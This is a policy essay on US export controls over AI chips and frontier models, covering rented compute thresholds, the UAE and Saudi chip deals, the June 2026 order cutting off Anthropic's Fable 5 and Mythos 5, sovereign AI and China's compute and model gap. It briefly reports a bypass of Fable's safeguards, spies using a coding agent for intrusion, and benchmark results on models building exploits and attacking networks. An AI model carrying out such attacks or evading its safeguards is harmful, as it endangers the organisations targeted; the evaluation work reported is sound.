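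A Chinese firm could also rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators, 2,800 in total, without putting any of them over the threshold. According to WilmerHale, this is because BIS measures the combined compute that restricted companies receive at one data centre or at linked ones. Training one large model across unconnected sites would be slow and awkward, but running finished models or training many small ones would be little affected. The same counting method means that two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each would put a single operator over the limit.

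The supplier mostly has to establish where companies are headquartered and who owns them, which is much easier to document than their intentions. Nobody has to show that the Malaysian operator intends harm or that the Chinese tenant is working for the army.

### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the strongest evidence against the view that chip policy follows trust in a country's form of government. Neither country's ruler can lose power in an election. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Even if each processor counts as only one B300 chip, each company could buy about 1.9 billion TPP, more than 150 times the threshold for renting to Chinese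 firms.

As a condition of approval, both companies had to meet what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", though people familiar with the deals declined to describe them. G42 had earlier promised to divest from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Some security officials in the Trump administration still worried that China's military might benefit through the two countries' ties with Beijing. There was also money involved, as the UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States.

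In July 2026 BIS took the UAE off its lists for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, and put it in Country Group A:5. According to the Federal Register, its reasons included military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion, and better Emirati export controls. Only the last concerns the security of the chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips, except for buyers on an approved list. The list includes all UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, as well as G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list.

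Approving a few large, closely watched buyers and checking the rest is a reasonable way to prevent diversion to China, but it is a poor way to prevent repression, because an Emirati start-up needs a licence while a government that no court or voter can remove does not. The same rule also made it easier for that government to receive some goods that the United States restricts under its crime-control category, which is meant partly to keep police equipment from abusive governments. Most of the evidence that AI strengthens repression concerns surveillance equipment, so this relaxation may matter more to people in the UAE than the chips do.

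Supporters of the agreements can argue that the alternative was worse. Analysts often call countries like these swing states, because they do business with both Washington and Beijing and could move closer to either. The G42 deal is a good example of using AI exports as a bargaining tool, one of the approaches Winter-Levy described in his 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The United States used the prospect of access to get G42 to give up its Chinese suppliers, rather than waiting for G42 to align with it before offering access.

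That is a real gain for the United States, but it changes what "trusted" means. A supplier that bargains this way rewards a state for changing sides, and the state may change back when someone makes a better offer. Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest suggests a reply. The UAE has strong reasons to keep its promises as long as it wants the next generation of chips and has a vast sum invested in a country that could freeze the money. Those reasons apply to promises that Washington cares about, such as keeping chips from Huawei, but they give the UAE no reason to treat dissidents better unless Washington makes that a condition too.

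Another defence is that American law governs these projects. American companies will run many of the data centres, and they answer to American courts and to BIS wherever they operate. The demand that G42 and Core42 become American companies is based on the same reasoning. An approved buyer also remains subject to the controls on rented compute, so it can't lease a large cluster to a Chinese firm without a licence. This defence is fairly convincing for a data centre that Microsoft owns and operates, because Microsoft would lose far more than one contract if it helped with diversion.

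But American law cannot protect the data centre itself, even though it can punish Microsoft's managers. Emirati police and soldiers control the site, which is why Amodei worried that a host government might seize a data centre. The chips would keep working for some time after a seizure, even if Washington stopped further sales. A seizure would be public and very expensive for the UAE, so it seems unlikely in ordinary times. The US has even less legal control over chips that the Emirati government buys for itself. A US licence condition could in principle forbid a particular use, but BIS no longer requires a licence for sales to these buyers.

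### What the lists track

Regime type explains little of the present system. Brazil and Indonesia, which regularly elect new presidents, are on the diversion list, while the UAE's armed forces can import the same chips without a licence. The 18 destinations favoured by the Diffusion Rule came closest to being a group of democracies, but BIS never enforced that rule.

Alliance with the United States better explains how the rules sort countries, particularly for Country Group A:5, but it can't explain why exports to Thailand, a treaty ally, now need licences, or the Diffusion Rule's treatment of Poland.

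Diversion risk is the most plausible explanation for the five-country list and for the exemption of American-owned buyers there. It also explains why the UAE's unlisted private companies still need licences. It doesn't easily explain why UAE ministries can buy advanced chips without a licence while Singaporean ministries can't. Both countries are busy re-export hubs, and BIS mentions the danger of smuggling networks in the same document that upgrades the UAE's status. BIS may have private evidence that Emirati controls have become better than Singapore's. Without such evidence, the obvious difference is what the UAE offered in return, and BIS listed investment and military help among its reasons.

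The H200 licences for Alibaba and Tencent are also hard to explain by alliance or diversion risk.

The third premise therefore holds best for a few hostile powers. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are authoritarian, unaligned with the United States and under embargo, so almost any sensible criterion would put them on the strictest list. For the many countries between them and America's closest allies, placement depends on which criterion officials apply, and they applied different ones in 2023, 2025 and 2026. American export rules have no column for what a government does with computing power at home, which a supplier would need if it wanted its lists to track misuse by governments.

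## Who may use the most capable models, and whether the supplier can be trusted

Until 2026, the companies that ran hosted models mostly decided who could use them. An American developer needed no export licence to sell subscriptions in Portugal or Nigeria, so OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules about which customers to serve. In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's rules, and everyone, including users in allied countries, lost access to the company's two best models.

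### How companies choose their users

A developer can sort users by location, ownership, nationality or the results of vetting. Location is the easiest to check. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. But a user in one of those countries can conceal their location with a foreign internet address, and a company there can sign up through a subsidiary abroad.

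In September 2025, Anthropic tried to stop companies in unsupported countries from getting access through subsidiaries abroad. It barred companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate, including any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from those countries. One of its main reasons was that the law in places like China can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services. Anthropic is therefore judging the state rather than the individual customer. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore loses access however honest its managers are, because they might be unable to refuse an order from Beijing.

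Rules like these mainly stop customers who obey them. In the same month, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies used Anthropic's coding agent through ordinary commercial accounts, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They caution that nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was.

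For models with strong hacking abilities, companies vet each customer. Anthropic offers its Mythos models to selected partners through Project Glasswing so they can find and fix flaws in their own software, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. This vetting comes closest to three-place trust, because the company asks whether a particular organisation will use a particular model for defence. Vetting is practical for a few hundred partners but not for the hundreds of millions of people who use a commercial chatbot.

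Nationality is the hardest to check. An account usually comes with an email address and a payment card but no passport, and many people live outside their country of citizenship. Anthropic had no system for sorting users by nationality when the US government ordered it to exclude foreigners.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

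On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States, some of whom were its own employees. The company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone, and businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

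On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, and the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports of about 100 partners. Mythos 5 therefore came back before the model with more safeguards, which a hospital in Berlin, for example, still couldn't use.

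The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed with the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding other partners, some of them foreign. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter blocked the reported way round Fable's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and computing power for research.

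Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. The department relied partly on a rule about diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some basis, but they knew of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal framework plausible on its face but also doubted that remote use counted as an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

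### What set it off

The government's case came mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein recounts it, a partner that both sides trusted had found a way past Fable's safeguards, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the breach gave users something close to a working cyberweapon and that export controls were a last resort. If he was right, the government had a good reason to act fast, because later restrictions would not undo what attackers had already learned about breaking into a bank or a power grid.

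Anthropic disputes most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had presented their evidence only verbally, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and could be found by other public models too. The partner turned out to be Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result. Anthropic ran these tests itself, although it says that government researchers at CAISI agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

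Other explanations for the order have circulated. Froman mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and another that the order escalated the Pentagon's feud with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the two sides settled through private letters, so no published standard explains what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

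Hoefer distinguishes two tests the government might have applied: whether a model lets adversaries do something they couldn't already do with other tools (an incremental-risk test), or simply whether it has a dangerous ability (a capability test). Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk test. The capability test is easier to administer and more cautious, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a capability test.

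### Allies cut off with adversaries

The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) complained that the June order treated a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo as if they were as dangerous as users in China or Iran. A policy based on trust would at least have distinguished Britain from Iran, but the order distinguished only Americans from everyone else.

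A nationality rule works only if developers check users' identities. The order's breadth might be defended on the grounds that Chinese spies had already used ordinary accounts, so a ban on Chinese users alone would not have kept them out. But spies who can pose as Germans could also pose as Americans, so the broader order has the same weakness. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need identity checks. If developers do start checking passports, governments will find it much easier to treat allies and adversaries differently.

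G7 leaders discussed a partial remedy when they met in France that month. A Reuters report carried by Euronext described a plan for "trusted partners", either countries or companies, that could use the restricted models to strengthen their cyber defences. Approving individual companies would let Washington admit a well-run bank in a country it has doubts about, while approving whole countries would create another list with the same problems as the existing lists for chips.

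### Who chooses the users now

Washington kept a role in access decisions after it lifted the order. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, republished by ChinaTechNews).

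By mid-October the administration had a framework for such decisions but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

The published American rules now deal mainly with chips and rented compute, while officials and companies settle access to the models themselves in private. Singapore could read the November 2026 chip rule, see that diversion was the stated reason, and argue back. But a government that can't get a frontier model may not know whether Washington distrusts its security, dislikes its foreign policy or hasn't thought about it at all, and outsiders can't check whether officials are judging trustworthiness.

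### Whether customers can trust the supplier

A customer has to trust the supplier of a hosted model more than the seller of a product it owns, because the supplier can easily withdraw access. A Malaysian company that has bought a chip can keep using it after a quarrel with Washington, but a French ministry that relies on a hosted model could lose access to it.

At the G7 meeting, President Macron made this a commercial argument. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Reuters. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026).

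The risk of losing access should deter a customer only if the expected loss exceeds the benefit of using the model. As a rough example, suppose a foreign bank gains 10 units a year by using an American frontier model instead of its best alternative, but would lose 100 if the model were suddenly cut off. The American model is worth choosing only if the chance of a shutdown that year is below 10% (10/100). If a tested backup cuts the loss to 20, the bank can accept a chance of up to 50% (10/20). Backup models may therefore make foreign customers more willing to buy American AI.

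Unreliable supply also weakens the supplier's influence over its customers. A buyer hoping to get the next model has less reason to keep its promises if Washington may cut off access regardless of how the buyer behaves, as it did to every allied user in June.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained the underlying power in a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence". A state at the hub of a global network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud platforms that serve them. They read the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. In their view, coercion encourages other states to leave the network, and repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

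The panopticon effect has attracted less attention in this dispute, but it may worry foreign governments as much. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it has promised to give US officials its threat reports before publishing them. Neither practice is evidence that American agencies read foreign ministries' questions, but a cautious ministry might still prefer a model on its own servers.

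Satellite navigation is the closest precedent. For years, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS). It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone led others to build their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo despite having been allied with the United States for decades. China developed BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS. The three projects cost tens of billions of dollars in total.

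The comparison with satellite navigation suggests that American assurances won't fully satisfy even close allies, but also that an alternative would be harder to sustain in AI. A navigation system stays useful for years after launch, and a receiver can use GPS and Galileo together. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a European equivalent would need new funding every year to keep up.

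### What smaller states can and cannot build

Woodward and Rogoyski, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, think that only a handful of states can train frontier models. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and one model is projected to cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

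They describe four cheaper things that almost any state could have, with costs that they give only as orders of magnitude.

| Capability | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic servers with open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
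| Testing and skills | People who can evaluate, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Control of data | Legal power over training data and the right to audit systems in use | Modest, mainly legal work |

During the June shutdown, customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover. A ministry with its own tested backup would have kept a working model even if the order had covered the older models too. Much defensive work in cybersecurity, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need the best model. But attackers may be using a better one, so Woodward and Rogoyski describe this kind of backup as a minimum capability rather than parity.

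Many projects that governments call sovereign AI are less independent than the name suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of tracked projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies still depends on American chips. Building one is still a real improvement, because a cloud company can cut the country off overnight, whereas a chip supplier can only refuse the next shipment.

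European politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for more autonomy. Fortune (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. But Euronews (2026) found that governments disagreed on how much to spend. An executive at the consultancy Capgemini, quoted in ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*, said that European cloud services could cost up to 40% more.

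Even a well-resourced country like Britain can't secure continued access to American models by building things, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating for it. They want published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies for those who lose access. A president's promise would be a weak guarantee, as Iran discovered when the nuclear deal collapsed, and a law would be harder to abandon. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should pass one if the government intends to keep blocking and unblocking models, and Anthropic also wants the government's power to block models to be based on a statute.

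### Did customers turn to Chinese models?

Critics of the order say it drove customers to Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives the most detail. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own new model as free of export-control risk.

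These launches show that suppliers saw a marketing opportunity, but not that customers switched suppliers. Z.ai and Rio can hardly have built their models in a day or two, so the order can explain at most when they released them and how they advertised them.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But the rise began in late 2024, long before the order, and lower prices could explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so their choices may be a poor guide to what ministries and banks do.

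James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking to less erratic suppliers, though he gave no figures. This is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence that foreign customers left American models faster after 12 June than before, and that they stayed away after Fable returned.

### Beijing's own limits

Customers who choose Chinese models because they distrust Washington then depend on Beijing. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that China is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models, so that foreigners could use them only under restrictive conditions. Jamison adds "if true" and gives no details of the plan. He sees an opportunity for the United States to win the customers China turns away.

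Beijing could act quickly if it wanted to. Compliance Week notes that since 2023 China has had a system for checking models before release, and would need only a few additions to control who receives them and whether their weights leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that if someone misused a Chinese model against Chinese interests, that might be enough to change official policy.

Washington might also restrict access to the Chinese alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July 2026 that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which led 179 founders and companies to write in protest. American policy could then affect both an ally's first choice of model and its backup.

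A government that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, provided it has enough hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3, the large open-weight model it released in July 2026. The government would also have no claim on the next version, which Beijing might not allow to leave China.

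## How far restrictions have kept advanced AI from China

Moonshot released Kimi K3 almost four years after the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. Later tests showed that the headline was exaggerated, but it was still reasonable to ask what the controls had achieved.

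The controls might limit how much compute China has, how capable its models are, or what its government can do with them. These don't always go together. China could have few chips but good models, or mediocre models that its police use very effectively. The case for trust-based access assumes that restrictions keep dangerous capabilities from distrusted states, but most of the evidence that the controls work is about chips.

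### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch multiplied the number of chips each company makes by their processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to about 23 million. The ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei raise its share of Nvidia's output to only 6%. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently.

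Other estimates are similar or lower. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' product plans that gives 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee in favour of stronger controls, cites the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, or about 1–2%. A B300 has about 3.4 times the processing power of an H100. If IFP converts chips the way Epoch does, its American total is about 23.5 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's figure for Nvidia alone. The two estimates would then differ mainly on Huawei's output, which IFP puts at no more than about 545,000 H100-equivalents.

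Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. In Epoch's breakdown, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as it could get in China in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

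The controls on chipmaking tools have a different weakness. No extreme ultraviolet lithography machine has gone to China since 2019, according to Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. But SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can print finer circuits than the previous generation of machines normally allows by exposing the most critical layers of a chip two to four times. It was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. (Smaller numbers mean denser and more advanced circuits.)

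In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 of these older machines in 2024. They think those machines alone could begin production of several million 7-nanometre silicon wafers a year, each of which yields many chips. The method is expensive. SMIC's 5-nanometre process may cost 40–50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips may be usable.

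Printing circuits is only one stage of production, which may explain why output is below 4% of Nvidia's despite that much capacity. SMIC can probably print more processors than Huawei has memory for. As Chinese memory production grows, Epoch expects the weakness of each chip to become the main limit, because SMIC is unlikely to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade. The older machines may therefore let China make many AI chips, but not very good ones. Feith, relying on *China's AI Chip Deficit* by McGuire, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful in 2027.

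### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese developers can use far more compute than Huawei makes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute and three-quarters of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The alleged $2.5 billion diversion of Supermicro servers also went through Malaysia, and Feith says the case would be the largest of its kind in American history. The trade gap and the Supermicro case may involve some of the same servers, so adding the two figures could double-count them. Feith also cites a Reuters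 report that Supermicro's buyers included two universities with close ties to China's army.

Renting computing power may soon matter as much as smuggling chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports IFP's estimate that rented foreign compute could be a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggested in May that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be raising China's AI compute by over 60%. That would make rented chips about 38% of the total (0.6/1.6), well above the quarter IFP estimates for the end of 2026. Both figures are estimates of the possible share, not counts of actual contracts.

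The US government has also approved direct sales of 879,868 chips to China. If all were H200s, they would have about as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. Many may never arrive, but any that do will add to China's compute through US policy rather than failed enforcement.

Estimates of the overall gap vary with the measure used. Epoch finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the current ratio at roughly 16 to 1. A study that Anthropic cites forecasts about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls. Since that is lower than 80,000 Hours' current figure, the two can't be measures of the same thing. All three estimates put China far behind, but by less than a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia would suggest.

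### How far behind the models are

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. It scored models on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 solves it half the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

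DeepSeek's own tests put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier. The difference from CAISI's results comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has not published, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them to make V4 look bad. DeepSeek was more modest in its technical paper, conceding a lag of about 3 to 6 months, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

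Epoch AI finds a smaller gap using an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, this is a reasonable but imperfect estimate of China's lag. Anthropic says Chinese developers now seem to keep their best models to themselves, which would make the true gap smaller, but American companies also hold back strong models, which would make it larger.

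If the worry is military use, hacking ability matters more than an average score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated attacks. Open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models would soon repeat the unusually large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

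### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The testers also ran a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models' ExploitBench score in the table comes from The Decoder.

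| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. Kimi K3 can therefore attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed reports.

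The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. It is the right comparison for judging what a government could do with its own country's models. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

Opinions on Kimi K3's general ability differed more. Fedasiuk said that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind and probably six. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that a lag of the same length covers more progress than it used to. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that over the past year evaluations kept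 showing China behind while people kept saying it was catching up.

### Did Chinese chips train these models?

The available reports mostly suggest that the best Chinese models were trained on American chips, so these models are not good evidence that China no longer needs such chips. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their newest models. Neither source is conclusive, because Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls and DePue made his claim in a post on X.

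Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, but a company can train a model on Nvidia hardware and then run it on Huawei's. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, using Huawei chips delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware. Epoch AI thinks developers can train on Chinese chips at extra cost, but expects them to prefer Western ones for the next few years because Chinese software is buggy and poorly documented. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027.

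Chinese developers that use Blackwell chips haven't necessarily smuggled them. Feith explains that Washington seems to have accidentally allowed Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to buy Blackwells when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS said a year later that such sales needed a licence. Until then, a Chinese developer could perhaps have trained a model in Malaysia on the best American chips without anyone breaking American law.

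### Why a large compute gap leaves a small model gap

Each further step in AI capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a country with a sixteenth of the compute doesn't get models a sixteenth as good. It gets models of the same quality later. Suppose capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year in both countries and one country has r times as much as the other, the lag in years is

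log r / log g.

With r = 16 and g = 10, the lag is about 1.2 years. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the lag would be two years. These growth rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that both countries spend the same share of their compute on building new models.

Chip restrictions probably don't keep Chinese companies from building advanced AI. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing developers. A Chinese company needs only enough chips for one good model, which is less than a tenth of America's total. The shortage will limit it more when it tries to run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users.

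Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower can skip experiments that others have shown to fail, copy methods that work, and train on outputs collected from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, about half the 13 to 14 months it would be behind if it couldn't follow American developers.

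### What the Chinese state can do with them

Using a model takes much less compute than creating one. Any ministry with 64 suitable chips can run Kimi K3, for example. If chips are scarce, the state can put its own needs ahead of commercial customers'.

Chip scarcity still limits uses of AI that have to run constantly for the whole population. Using a model to read every private message in China would take an enormous number of chips, while a hacking team may need only a few copies of the model. So far, the controls have probably done more to limit the scale of new kinds of surveillance than to stop targeted uses, and they do very little to limit facial recognition.

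The restrictions have had their clearest effect on advanced hacking, where the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well behind models released months earlier. But UK AISI says the window this gives defenders is short.

China may also make better use of the models it has. Chan told a congressional committee that limited compute and capital, along with Beijing's own priorities, have led China to focus on efficiency, wide adoption and physical uses of AI. A country that puts a six-month-old model into thousands of factories and drones could gain more than a rival with a better model that few people use, and tests of frontier models would not measure that advantage.

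### Do the controls fail, or do they leak?

One interpretation of this evidence is that the controls fail because chips no longer matter enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that China has less compute, but argues that developers can compensate with more efficient methods and that smuggling is too profitable to stop. Its main example is DeepSeek's cheap, capable models. If this is right, tighter enforcement would burden American companies and their customers without setting Chinese models back much.

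The other interpretation is that the controls work but leak. Feith and Anthropic point out that executives at Chinese AI companies call the shortage of chips their main constraint. Anthropic adds that efficient methods don't replace compute, because developers need compute to discover them. On this view, Chinese models are close to the frontier partly because their developers use American chips, and closing the leaks would leave the models further behind.

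The size of the lag doesn't show whether controls work but leak or chips matter little, because both interpretations predict good Chinese models as long as the leaks continue. A large fall in the compute available to Chinese developers would help distinguish them, and the November 2026 rule on rented compute might cause one. If controls work but leak, developers that relied on rented chips should then release models later and fall further behind than those that didn't, whereas there should be no such difference if chips matter little.

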